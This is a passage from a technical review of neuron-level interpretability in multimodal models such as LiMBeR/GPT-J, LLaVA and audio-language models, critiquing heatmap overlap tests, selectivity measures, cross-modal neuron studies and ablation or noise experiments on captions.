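Decoded tokens describe only a neuron's output. A neuron that detects horses must also respond to them. It must be active on the part of the picture that shows the horse, and more active for pictures with horses than for pictures without them. It must also do this for different horses in different settings, not just in the photograph where researchers found it.

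A neuron can meet one requirement and fail another. A neuron that responds to any large foreground object will be active on a horse, but equally active on a bus. If a neuron responds to grass, it may be more active for pictures of horses than for pictures of kitchens, even if it is never active on the horse itself.

### Comparing activations with object outlines

Schwettmann and colleagues tested location in GPT-J by turning each neuron's activations into a heatmap. They arranged its 196 activations, one per image token, in the original 14-by-14 grid and enlarged this to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation. Keeping only the pixels above the 95th percentile gave a mask of the places where the neuron is most active. COCO provides object outlines, so they could compare the two by intersection over union (IoU):

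IoU = area inside both mask and outline / area inside at least one of them

An IoU of 1 means the mask and the outline are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. In the 16-cell example below, the mask keeps the top quarter of the cells instead of the top 5 percent, and H marks the cells inside the horse's outline.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
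| Row 2 | 0.3 | 2.1 H | 1.8 H | 0.2 H |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 1.9 H | 0.9 H | 0.1 H |
| Row 4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The mask consists of the four cells with values 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.2, and three of these are on the horse. The horse covers six cells, so the mask and the horse together cover 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 cells, and the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43.

A four-cell mask could not score above 4/6 here, even if all of it were on the horse. The real test has a similar limit. If the percentile is specific to each picture, as the description suggests, every mask covers 5 percent of the picture. The highest possible IoU for an object that fills a quarter of the picture is then 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. A low score may therefore mean either that the neuron is active in the wrong place or that the object is large.

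Schwettmann and colleagues ran the test on 12 COCO categories, using pictures with a single annotated object. In all 12, the masks of the high-scoring neurons matched the object better than the masks of neurons picked at random from the same layers. Object size affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference.

Random neurons are a weak baseline. Many are probably almost inactive on a given picture, but the percentile rule still gives each one a full-sized mask where its activations are largest. The high-scoring neurons must be active somewhere, because activation is part of their score. The subject of a photograph is also often near the centre, so a neuron that favours central patches could beat a random one without detecting anything in particular. A stricter baseline would be neurons that score highly for a picture of something else.

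### Neurons that find the object but decode to unrelated words

The published examples show that overlap says little about which concept a neuron detects. In one picture, the horse neuron L14.u2019 is among several with substantial overlap:

| Neuron | Some decoded tokens | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| L7.u3273 | "ride", "riders", "ridden" | 0.53 |
| L6.u11916 | "herd", "racing", "horses" | 0.52 |
| L14.u2019 | "horses", "racing", "ponies" | 0.36 |
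| L9.u5970 | "construct", "performance", "global" | 0.32 |

The horse neuron's IoU is only slightly higher than that of a neuron whose words have nothing to do with horses. In another picture, L8.u13681, which decodes to "sandwiches", "foods" and "salad", has an IoU of 0.45. L11.u14710 has nearly the same IoU, 0.41, although it decodes to "Search", "Follow" and "Early". Decoding may miss what these neurons do through later layers, but they may also just respond to whatever stands out in the picture.

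Individual neurons score from 0.06 to 0.68 across the eight example pictures. For one picture, L7.u3030 ("island", "shore") scores 0.11 and L7.u14218 ("docks", "Coast", "swimming") scores 0.09. Their words suggest that they respond to the setting rather than the object, although a large object would also explain the low scores.

Even if a neuron's activity perfectly matches an object's outline, the match doesn't establish which concept the neuron responds to. Xu and colleagues show a neuron that is highly active on zebras, but the words that activate it are "walking", "running" and "standing". It may respond to what the animals are doing, which an outline can't distinguish from the animals themselves.

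Pan and colleagues made similar heatmaps for LLaVA as illustrations, but did not calculate overlap scores. For a picture that LLaVA described as "a man wearing a yellow hat and smiling", they averaged the activations of the top 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons for "man" and for "hat". The maps for each word mainly highlighted what it named. In the 2023 version of the study, the researchers add that the maps changed little as the number of neurons grew, which they take as a sign of reliability. This similarity also means that being active in the right place does not distinguish the top neuron from hundreds of others.

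### The original test counts false alarms

The outline test comes from research on image classifiers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units in these networks with 1,197 labelled concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and whole objects. They set one threshold for each unit so that only the top 0.5 percent of its activations across the dataset exceeded it. They added up the intersections and unions over all relevant images, including those without the concept, and called the unit a detector for that concept if the resulting IoU was above 0.04.

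With a fixed threshold, a unit can have an empty mask on some pictures and a large one on others. Suppose a unit's mask covers the horse exactly in one picture but also covers an equal area in each of nine pictures without horses. Its IoU is 1 for the horse picture and 1/10 over all ten. The GPT-J test uses only pictures that contain the object, so this unit would get a perfect score.

Bau and colleagues also used a stronger baseline than random units. They randomly rotated a layer of 256 units in the classifier AlexNet, which replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contains the same information, and the rest of the network could be adjusted to classify images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so individual units in that layer match concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. The same comparison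 in GPT-J would help show whether individual neurons overlap with objects better than most directions in a layer do.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 IoU cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues show reach only 0.30, and overlap does not establish that the network uses a unit for that concept. A label with a low IoU can still be useful, however. For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of human-written labels.

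### Ten classes of ImageNet pictures

Schwettmann and colleagues also tested whether GPT-J's neurons are more active for images of the class they were selected for, using ten varied ImageNet classes. For each of 200 training images per class, they found the 100 neurons with the highest attribution scores among those that decode to dictionary words. For each class, they kept the 20 neurons that made this top 100 for the most images. They then measured these neurons' mean activation over all image tokens in the validation images of all ten classes.

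Each group of 20 was most active on the class the researchers had selected it for. They didn't use the validation images to select neurons, so the result can't be an accident of particular training pictures. It is also evidence that the attribution score doesn't just pick out neurons that are active on every picture. However, the dictionary filter would already have removed neurons such as L9.u15864, which scores highly for almost any picture but doesn't decode to words, so the result isn't evidence about them.

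Averaging over 20 neurons can also hide large differences between them. If two neurons have an activation of 5 on their own class and 0.5 elsewhere, and the other 18 have an activation of 1 on everything, the group averages 1.4 on its own class and 0.95 elsewhere, so it looks selective even though 18 of its neurons are not.

The selection method also makes the result less surprising. Activation is part of the attribution score, so a neuron is selected for a class partly because it is active on pictures of that class, and it will probably be active on new pictures of that class too. Selecting neurons by activation alone and repeating the measurement would show how much of the preference comes from the selection method.

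Scenery is also a problem because the mean covers every image token, not just those on the object. Schwettmann and colleagues describe a neuron, L12.u9058, that decodes to "swimming", "swim", "fishes" and "water" and is most active on areas of water in various scenes. If one class were a species of fish photographed mostly in water, this neuron would look selective for the fish. Sato and Takagi's method handles this better because inpainting removes the object but leaves most of its surroundings.

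### Telling horses from hoofed animals

A neuron may respond selectively to a concept that is broader or narrower than its label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active for pets. In a test set of six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
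|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" seems as good a description as "pet" if we look only at the pictures that activate the neuron, and "dog" seems just as good if we look only at the pictures that fit the description. Only IoU singles out "pet", because it counts both the pictures that activate the neuron without fitting the description and the pictures that fit the description without activating the neuron.

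Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 measures used to evaluate descriptions of neurons. A good measure should give a lower score when the correct concept is made too narrow, by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad, by adding labels. Only five measures passed both checks, including IoU. One that failed was the difference in mean activation between pictures with and without the concept.

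The ImageNet test relies on a comparison much like the one that failed. Suppose one neuron has activation 2 for horses and 0 for everything else, while another has activation 2 for all hoofed animals. If horses are the only hoofed animals among the ten classes, the two neurons get identical results. GPT-J may have neurons of the broader kind, such as the "livestock" neuron L5.u4530. Ten very different classes make this confusion more likely, whereas similar classes such as horses, cows, zebras and donkeys would help to tell the two kinds apart.

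IoU can pass the checks and still give unreliable scores. In the example, IoU distinguishes "pet" from "dog" because the calculation includes the cat, which activates the neuron but doesn't fit "dog". The outline test in GPT-J leaves out pictures without the object, so it loses much of this advantage.

### How much the image encoder has already done

A selective neuron may be passing on a distinction the encoder made. BEIT's output must differ between horses and buses, or GPT-J could not caption them differently. Any neuron whose input weights have a larger dot product with the typical horse token than with the typical bus token will be more active for horses. With 16,384 neurons in each layer, many should prefer horses even if their role in the model has nothing to do with horses.

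Work on visual features suggests that a model can distinguish many things in an image without the language model's feed-forward neurons. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows sparse-autoencoder units that activate on faces, towers or flags. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) finds units in visual representations that respond reliably to particular textures or object parts, and "always-on" units that stay highly active whatever the picture shows.

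GPT-J's neurons could still be translating, because a translating neuron also links horse tokens to the word "horse", which BEIT can't do. But the ImageNet result covers only activations, so it isn't evidence of that link. The evidence has to come from neurons whose decoded tokens match the pictures that activate them, and from how the caption changes when those neurons are altered.

### Shuffling the image tokens

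Pan and colleagues tested consistency within a picture and between pictures, using 1,000 photographs from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned Flickr images. For the test within a picture, they shuffled the image tokens before giving them to the language model, which then wrote a new caption. They checked how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons for a noun stayed the same. More did when they ranked neurons by their own direct score than by the gradient score.

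The test shuffles the image tokens after the encoder has processed the picture. The token for the horse's head still carries whatever the encoder computed from the head and its surroundings, and only its place in the sequence changes. The test shows that the neurons do not depend much on the order of the tokens. Testing whether they recognise a horse elsewhere in the scene would require moving the horse before encoding the picture. In InstructBLIP, the 32 image tokens do not correspond to places in the picture even before shuffling.

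Pan and colleagues could also only compare nouns that appeared in both captions. If shuffling made the model stop mentioning a horse, the results excluded that noun, even though the neurons are most likely to have changed in such cases.

### Five pictures with the same noun

For the comparison between pictures, the researchers took five images whose captions shared a noun and calculated what share of the top 100 neurons was common to them. The published version reports results for several frequent nouns:

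| Model | Shared neurons, direct score | Shared neurons, gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Over 20% | Mostly under 10% |
| InstructBLIP | Mostly over 40% | Mostly under 30% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Mostly over 40% | Mostly under 20% |

These shares are far above chance, since five random sets of 100 neurons would almost never have a single one in common.

Chance is the wrong comparison, however, because the word is the same in all five cases. The static part of the direct score is therefore fixed, and only the activation can change from picture to picture. Suppose neuron A's output weights give "horse" a static score of 3, and neuron B's give it 0.5:

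| | Activation, horse picture | Score for "horse" | Activation, boat picture | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Neuron B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A ranks first for every picture of a horse, although its activation hardly depends on what the picture shows. Neuron B distinguishes the two pictures perfectly but ranks lower. A list full of neurons like A would be very stable across the five images. Pan and colleagues could check for this by scoring neurons for the word "horse" while the model processes a picture of a boat. They could then remove the neurons that still rank highly.

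The same problem affects the comparison between the two scores. The gradient score comes from the image tokens, which differ between pictures, while the direct score comes from the position just before the model writes the noun, and that noun is the same each time. Lower overlap for the gradient score may mean that it finds less consistent neurons, or that it depends more on what each picture looks like.

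### Related and random words

Pan and colleagues' measure of specificity starts from the highest-scoring neuron for each image. They calculated its average score for related words and for words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The averages over 1, 5 and 10 words were:

| Model | Words | 1 word | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Related | 3.549 | 2.920 | 2.333 |
| LLaVA | Random | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
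| InstructBLIP | Related | 2.504 | 2.133 | 1.774 |
| InstructBLIP | Random | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Related | 1.949 | 1.637 | 1.295 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The published table also has a column for 50 words, where the averages for related words are 0.467, 0.355 and 0.259. Each is a fifth of the average for ten words, which would result from adding up only ten scores and dividing by 50. The drop is therefore probably a calculation error.

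Related words score far higher than random words, but this gap is almost no evidence that the neurons respond to particular things in the image. The related words are those the neuron favours most, so they score higher by definition. For a given neuron and image, the activation is the same for every word and only scales all the scores up or down. A neuron equally active for horses, boats and kitchens would show the same gap.

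Another comparison is between the nouns in a single caption. LLaVA described one picture as a hotel lobby with a reception desk, a potted plant and a wall mural featuring angels. The top neuron for each noun generally scored higher for that noun than for the others. This is closer to a test of specificity, because the model may draw on different parts of the picture as it writes each word. But the picture stays the same, so the differences may come from the words already written or from the word being scored. An experiment could separate the effect of the picture from that of the text by measuring the "desk" neuron's activation before the same words, in one picture with a desk and an edited copy without it.

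## Does the same neuron carry a concept in pictures and in text?

Heatmaps and class comparisons show how a neuron responds to pictures, but not whether it carries the same concept in text. To carry the concept of a horse in both, a neuron would have to be active for horses in pictures and in text without a picture, and much less active for other subjects in either form. Its activation would also need to have the same effect on the output in both cases, such as making "horse" more likely.

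A model could caption a picture of a horse correctly even if it used one set of neurons for pictures of horses and another for sentences about horses, as long as both sets promoted the word "horse". A good caption therefore doesn't prove that the same neuron carries the concept in both. CLIP's shared responses to an animal and its written name don't prove it either, because its image encoder receives both as pixels.

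### What a frozen text model can show

LiMBeR is the most telling case because GPT-J learned its weights from text alone, so Schwettmann and colleagues' neuron L14.u2019 must promote "horses" because of training on text. That doesn't show what activates the neuron in text, though. Promoting "horses" is useful wherever that word is likely to come next, such as after "She learned to ride", where no horse has been mentioned yet. The neuron could therefore respond to riding in text and to the animal in pictures, which are related but different concepts.

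The projector could produce such a mismatch because it is trained only to produce correct captions. If a neuron that detects riding also promotes the word "horse", the projector can learn to activate it for any picture of a horse, even one without a rider.

Schwettmann and colleagues report how the neurons they studied respond to pictures, but not to text. Running GPT-J on sentences about horses, riding, cows and boats, without pictures, would show which of these topics activate L14.u2019.

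Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, compared image and text inputs in frozen language models, including Vicuna-1.5-7B, but looked at weights rather than neurons. They scored each weight by its size and by how strongly a set of examples activated its input, and kept the top 70 or 50 percent. The weights kept for questions about images and those kept for captions without images had an IoU of 0.65. The IoU between the weights kept for two sets of image questions was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

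These figures are less impressive when compared with chance, since two random selections of 70 percent would have an IoU of 0.54, and two of 50 percent would have 0.33. The overlap is also increased because a weight's size is the same for every input and because image questions contain text. Even a real overlap would show only that the model uses many of the same weights for pictures and text, not that a given neuron represents the same thing in both.

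### Neurons that are active on both kinds of token

Xu and colleagues used about 23,000 image-text pairs to examine all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They classified a neuron as visual, text or multi-modal only if its strongest responses were clearly to image tokens, text tokens or both. They repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5, another open vision-language model.

| Type of neuron | Share in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Approximate number | Share in InternVL 2.5 | Mean correlation of predicted and real activations (LLaVA) |
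|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 19,000 | 8.6% | 0.160 |
| Text | 14.2% | 50,000 | 5.6% | 0.240 |
| Multi-modal | 5.5% | 19,400 | 3.5% | 0.235 |

About three quarters of LLaVA's neurons did not clearly belong to any type. Multi-modal neurons were more common in the high layers, which fits the evidence that image tokens become more like text as they pass through the model. But LLaVA uses image tokens especially in layers 15–24, so a neuron that responds to an image token in a later layer may have little influence on the caption.

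The last column gives scores for automatic explanations of the neurons. One model described what activates each neuron, and a simulator used that description to predict the neuron's activations. A correlation of 0.24 means the predictions account for only about 6 percent of the variation. Xu and colleagues show examples where the predictions fit well, including a text neuron that is consistently active on the first word of each sentence, but on average the descriptions leave out most of what a neuron does. This weakens the case that multi-modal neurons represent the same concept in pictures and text, because that case depends on describing the neurons correctly.

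Another problem is that Xu and colleagues recorded activations on text tokens while the image was also in the input. Attention may have brought information from the picture to the text tokens, so a neuron that responds only to image content could be active on both image and text tokens and count as multi-modal. Running the same text without the image would identify such neurons.

### The word the model is about to write

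Neurons at the last position have a different problem. Suppose a neuron in layer 31 promotes "church" and is active just before the model writes that word in a caption. It may be active whenever "church" is the likely next word, even after the text "They got married in the village" with no picture. The picture would then affect the neuron only by making that word likely.

This explanation is most plausible for the neurons that Pan and colleagues found, because their method scores neurons for each noun just before the model writes it. Fang and colleagues report that the neurons selected by their method, NAM, are invariant across modalities, but NAM's score also depends on the output word.

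Activations at image tokens avoid the problem because they can't depend on a word that the model writes later. However, the gradient score used to choose which neurons to study still depends on that word.

To separate the possibilities at the last position, researchers would need to vary the picture and the next word independently. An idealised version of the experiment would give these results:

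| Input | Likely next word | Neuron for the output word | Neuron for the picture | Neuron for the concept in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a church, "A picture of a" | church | Active | Active | Active |
| The same photograph, "The sky in this picture is" | blue | Inactive | Active | Active |
| No picture, "They got married in the village" | church | Active | Inactive | Active |
| No picture, "The church was locked, so we went" | home | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

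If the neuron is inactive in the second row, attention may not have brought information about the church to the last position, because naming the colour of the sky doesn't require it. Researchers would therefore also have to record the neuron at the image tokens. The activity of real neurons would probably differ by degree, so the experiment would need many pictures and sentences for each concept, as well as other concepts for comparison.

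### Partial versions of the control

Nobody appears to have run this whole experiment on individual neurons in an image-captioning model. The closest work is *Same Task, Different Circuits*, in which Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. For counting, the model received either a picture of several objects or a list of their names, followed by the same question. The other tasks included arithmetic and recalling facts about a person or landmark.

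For the picture and text forms of each task, the researchers estimated how much every attention head and feed-forward neuron contributed to the answer at each position. They kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance, which they call a circuit. They then measured the overlap between the picture circuit and the text circuit, where 0 percent is the overlap of random sets and 100 percent means identical sets. The overlap was close to zero for the positions holding the picture or the list, 12 percent on average for the question, and 38 percent for the last position.

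The near-zero overlap is evidence that these models don't process a picture and its description with the same neurons, but it doesn't rule out a neuron that carries the concept of a horse in both. A circuit contains the components that matter for a whole task, averaged over many prompts, so it may leave out a neuron that is useful only when a horse appears. The percentages also average attention heads and neurons together.

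The overlap is highest at the last position, as we would expect if many of the shared components promote the answer word. Even there, most components differ. Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the components at the last position in one circuit with those from the other, and performance hardly fell. It also hardly fell when they swapped the components for the question, but it fell more when they swapped those for the picture or list. Different sets of neurons can therefore do much the same job, so a model can give the same answer to a picture and to text without a shared neuron.

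Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, gave LLaVA-1.5 pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow or on a bed. They recorded neuron activity at the word "meadow" in a question about each image. Most neurons' activity changed little between the two images. A small group, mainly in the middle layers, was more active when the thing named in the question was missing from the picture, regardless of what it was.

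Setting 900 of these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on questions about missing things from 48.0 to 41.5 percent, while doing the same to random neurons gave 48.5 percent. These neurons therefore help the model detect mismatches between picture and text. Kim and colleagues pooled the activations for all words, so their result for the other neurons could hide exceptions. If a neuron's response to "meadow" depended on the picture but its responses to other words did not, the pooled figures would barely change.

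Hallucinations are a natural version of the control, because the model writes a word for something that isn't in the picture. *FADE* (2026) measured how much whole layers contributed to the correct answer. In layers 16–22, the feed-forward contribution averaged +8.4 for 40 correct answers and −3.5 for 10 wrong ones, while attention supported the correct answer in both groups. The sample is small, but it suggests that feed-forward layers can promote a word against the evidence in the picture. Comparing a "church" neuron in correct and hallucinated mentions of a church would show how much its activation depends on a church being in the picture.

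Other comparisons use sparse autoencoders, whose features combine many neurons. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) asked LLaVA to define a concept without a picture ("What is a clock?") and to describe a picture of the concept without naming it. Similar features were active in both cases for nearly all the concepts examined, though this was reported as a qualitative observation. Asking the model not to name the object helps keep that word out of the comparison. But the features were taken from LLaVA's written response, which is text about the same concept in both cases, so the overlap doesn't show that the features respond to the image itself.

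Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, required a feature's concept to match across pictures and text, which Xu and colleagues' rule does not. For each of 5,000 autoencoder features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a larger model described the pictures and the text that activated the feature most. The researchers counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough, and found 132 multimodal, 470 visual and 2,291 textual features. Only 249 features had both descriptions, and the multimodal count fell from 223 to 23 as the similarity threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9. The larger model received the accompanying text when describing pictures and the accompanying image when describing text, which would tend to make the descriptions agree.

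### A stricter test with sound

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (October 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its models process sound instead of images but have a similar design, with an audio encoder connected to a language model first trained on text. The researchers tested nine animal sounds, five emotions, eight spoken languages and the speaker's gender.

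They ran the model once on audio, such as an angry voice followed by a question about the speaker's emotion, and once on text alone, such as "The speaker feels angry". They averaged each neuron's activation over the audio tokens in the first run and over the text tokens in the second. Because the audio comes before the question, activations on the audio tokens cannot depend on the answer the model is about to give.

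For each label, such as "angry", the researchers took each neuron's activation and subtracted its average activation for the other labels of the same kind. This removes neurons that are active whatever the input. They then selected the 100 or 200 neurons with the largest difference for audio and for text, and measured the overlap between the two sets by IoU. The table gives the average overlap for matching labels, such as a dog's bark and text about a dog, followed by the average for mismatched labels, such as a bark and text about a cat.

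| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 0.245 / 0.093 | 0.264 / 0.100 | 0.094 / 0.075 |
| Emotion | 0.174 / 0.113 | 0.202 / 0.115 | 0.121 / 0.074 |
| Spoken language | 0.177 / 0.089 | 0.216 / 0.090 | 0.125 / 0.087 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.144 / 0.070 | 0.098 / 0.072 | 0.127 / 0.046 |

For animal sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni, an overlap of 0.245 means the two sets of 200 neurons share about 79. Sets with mismatched labels, such as a bark and text about a cat, share about 34, so about that much of the overlap is unrelated to the particular animal. Two random sets would usually share none, so comparing only with random neurons would have made even the mismatched pairs look strongly related.

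To test whether the remaining gap could be due to chance, the researchers paired the audio labels with the text labels in every possible order. Nine animals can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 no other order produced as large a gap as the correct one. The gap was statistically significant for animals, emotions and languages in all three models. Gender has only two labels, too few for this test.

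The researchers also checked whether the shared neurons affect what the model recognises. To steer an angry recording towards "happy", they took each neuron shared for "happy" and subtracted its average activation on text about anger from its average on text about happiness. They then added a multiple of this difference to the neuron's activation while the model processed the recording. In 42 of 72 cases, counting each label once per model, this made the target answer significantly more common than steering random neurons did. At the strongest setting, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20 percent without steering and at most 45 percent with random neurons.

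The model answers with the letter of an option, so promoting the word "happy" at the last position could not easily produce this result. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers repeated the experiment while changing only the audio tokens. The effect was weaker on average, but the model still answered "happy" for all silent recordings, compared with at most 30 percent for random neurons.

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and attribute, setting the shared neurons to zero reduced accuracy on that attribute before it affected the other attributes. The result for one of the ten, gender in Audio Flamingo 3, was not reliable when the researchers resampled the test data. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, replacing "angry" with "furious" and the other labels with synonyms selected many of the same neurons, and removing the neurons selected this way reduced accuracy almost as much. At least in that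 case, the neurons seem to respond to the emotion and not just to a particular word.

DeSTA2.5-Audio, the only one of the three with a frozen language model, showed the weakest effects. Steering worked for 7 of its 24 labels, compared with 18 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17 in Audio Flamingo 3. Training the language model on audio may therefore create or strengthen much of the sharing, in which case results from LLaVA or Qwen2.5-VL would not apply to GPT-J. But DeSTA2.5-Audio also uses a different language model and receives a transcript of any speech, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing.

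For pictures, Kravets and colleagues ran a similar intervention in frozen language models, using sparse-autoencoder features learned from text. They could turn the description "A running dog" into "A running cat" by changing these features only at the image tokens on the animal. Their method beat the best method based on visual features alone by 35 percent at removing objects and 47 percent at replacing them. However, they had trained the projector to make image tokens fit the text features, so the result doesn't show that ordinary caption training produces the same match. They also tested features, not neurons. Qwen2.5-Omni accepts pictures as well as sound, so researchers could repeat the audio experiment with photographs in the same model.

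## What happens to captions when neurons are removed or rewritten

If a neuron helps put "horse" into a caption, removing it should make that word less likely, and changing its output weights should change the caption in a predictable way. These experiments provide stronger evidence than attribution scores or heatmaps because the researcher alters the neuron and observes the result. The conclusions they support depend on how the neurons are altered, how many are altered at once, and what the results are compared with.

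### Four ways to alter a neuron

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the equation for text models, in which ablation removes the neuron's row of output weights from the layer's output and leaves the layer's other neurons unchanged.

Mean ablation sets a neuron's activation to its average over many inputs, so the neuron keeps its average contribution and loses only the part that varies between pictures. This matters for neurons that promote a word regardless of the picture. In the following example, two neurons each add 1 to the logit of "horse" per unit of activation, and one picture in ten shows a horse.

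| | Activation, horse pictures | Activation, other pictures | Fall in "horse" logit, zero ablation | Fall in "horse" logit, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that responds to horses | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Neuron that is always active | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the two neurons look equally important for a horse picture, but mean ablation shows a difference between them. Zeroing a neuron can also make the caption worse simply because zero is an abnormal value for that neuron. If a gated neuron's activation is close to 4 on every input, setting it to zero may give later layers an input unlike anything in training.

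Adding noise to a neuron's activation or output weights corrupts its contribution without removing it. If the caption changes, later processing is sensitive to the neuron's output, but the original content may not have been necessary. Weight editing replaces the output weights with chosen ones. A successful edit proves that the neuron can control a word, but not that it was responsible for the original word.

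### Removing thousands of neurons from GPT-J

For each image in COCO's validation set, Schwettmann and colleagues ranked GPT-J's neurons by their gradient score for the caption's first noun. They then removed neurons, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the noun's probability. Removing 6,400 neurons, about 1.4 percent of the model's total, reduced the probability by 80 percent on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly affected it.

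The gradient score therefore finds neurons that matter, but the test shows this only for thousands of neurons removed together. If a noun's probability falls from 50 to 10 percent, its logit has dropped by about 2.2 relative to the alternatives. The highest individual score in the published lists is 0.0214, so a drop that large would take about a hundred neurons of that strength, and most are much weaker. The test gives no reason to think that removing L14.u2019 alone would stop GPT-J from mentioning a horse.

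The published captions give a better idea of the damage:

| Neurons removed | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |
| 50 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man and his horse |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake | the soldiers on the road |
| 400 | a lion and a lioness | a man in a kayak on a lake | the soldiers |
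| 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water | the soldiers |
| 6,400 random | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |

GPT-J still writes grammatical phrases after 6,400 neurons are removed. The captions often keep some details from the scene, such as animals or water, but not always. For a photograph of a cake, the caption became "a man who is a fan of football" with 3,200 neurons removed and "the day" with 6,400 removed.

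Small shifts can also change the output when candidates are close. With 200 neurons removed, the first photograph's caption went back from "a lion and a zebra" to "a dog and a cat".

The first noun in the third photograph's caption was "man", so the researchers removed neurons that scored highly for "man", but the horse disappeared from the caption as well. Perhaps some of those neurons also carried information about the horse, or perhaps "and his horse" was an unlikely continuation once GPT-J had written "the soldiers". Measuring the probability of "horse" after the fixed words "a man and his" would distinguish these explanations.

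Removing only neurons that decode to readable tokens also changed the captions, but in several examples more neurons had to be removed. The model still captioned the surfing photograph "a surfer riding a wave" with 1,600 readable neurons removed, but removing the top 1,600 neurons regardless of readability changed the caption to "a girl in a red dress walking on the beach". Some difference is inevitable because the filtered list includes lower-ranked neurons. Still, neurons that decode to word fragments seem to contribute substantially to the captions.

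Schwettmann and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove the neurons selected for one picture and caption a different one. Some of the 6,400 probably help with captions in general, like L9.u15864, which scores highly for almost any photograph. They also do not say whether they removed the neurons only at the image tokens. If they removed them everywhere, part of the effect may come from disrupting how GPT-J processes the prompt and the caption so far.

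### Adding noise to five neurons

Pan and colleagues altered far fewer neurons. For each noun in a LLaVA caption, they took the five neurons with the highest direct scores and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to all of their output weights. They then had the model recaption the same picture.

LLaVA's original caption for one image described a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" made the model write a fluent description of a tree without mentioning the sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "tree" made it repeat phrases about "Hamon's Garden", and adding noise to those for "branches" made it produce a string of meaningless syllables. Adding noise to five random neurons did not change the caption.

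The paper reports results for 22 nouns in five pictures but gives no averages. The noun disappeared from the caption in 18 cases, and in at least four of these the rest of the output also broke down into repetition or nonsense. In the other four cases the noun remained. For example, LLaVA still mentioned a village after the researchers disrupted its neurons for "village".

Sometimes the model used a different word for the same thing. Adding noise to the neurons for "man" replaced it with "a person", and adding noise to those for "field" replaced it with "countryside". In these cases, the model apparently still recognised the man and the field.

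The gibberish may come from the size of the noise. Each neuron's output weights in this LLaVA model form a vector of 5,120 numbers, so the added noise vector has a length of about 36. Individual weights in such models are typically a few hundredths, which would give the original vector a length of 1 or 2. The experiment therefore replaces the neuron's output with a much larger random vector wherever the neuron is active, including at positions unrelated to the noun.

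As in the heatmap test, random neurons are a weak baseline. The layer multiplies the noise by the neuron's activation, so even large noise on a nearly inactive neuron adds little to the residual stream. A fairer test would disrupt five neurons that are equally active but decode to unrelated tokens.

### Rewriting the word a neuron promotes

Because noise sometimes removed a noun cleanly, Pan and colleagues tried replacing it with a word of their choice. They kept the top five neurons for the original word and trained a change Δw to each one's output weights w, using the loss

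loss = o × (w′ · v_old − w′ · v_new) + β × ‖Δw‖

Here w′ is w + Δw, o is the neuron's activation on the picture, and v_old and v_new are the word vectors of the two words. The first part is the neuron's direct score for the old word minus its score for the new one, so reducing it raises the new word's score relative to the old word's. The second part penalises large changes, to protect other words. The procedure needs only the activation and the weights, so it doesn't run the full model during training.

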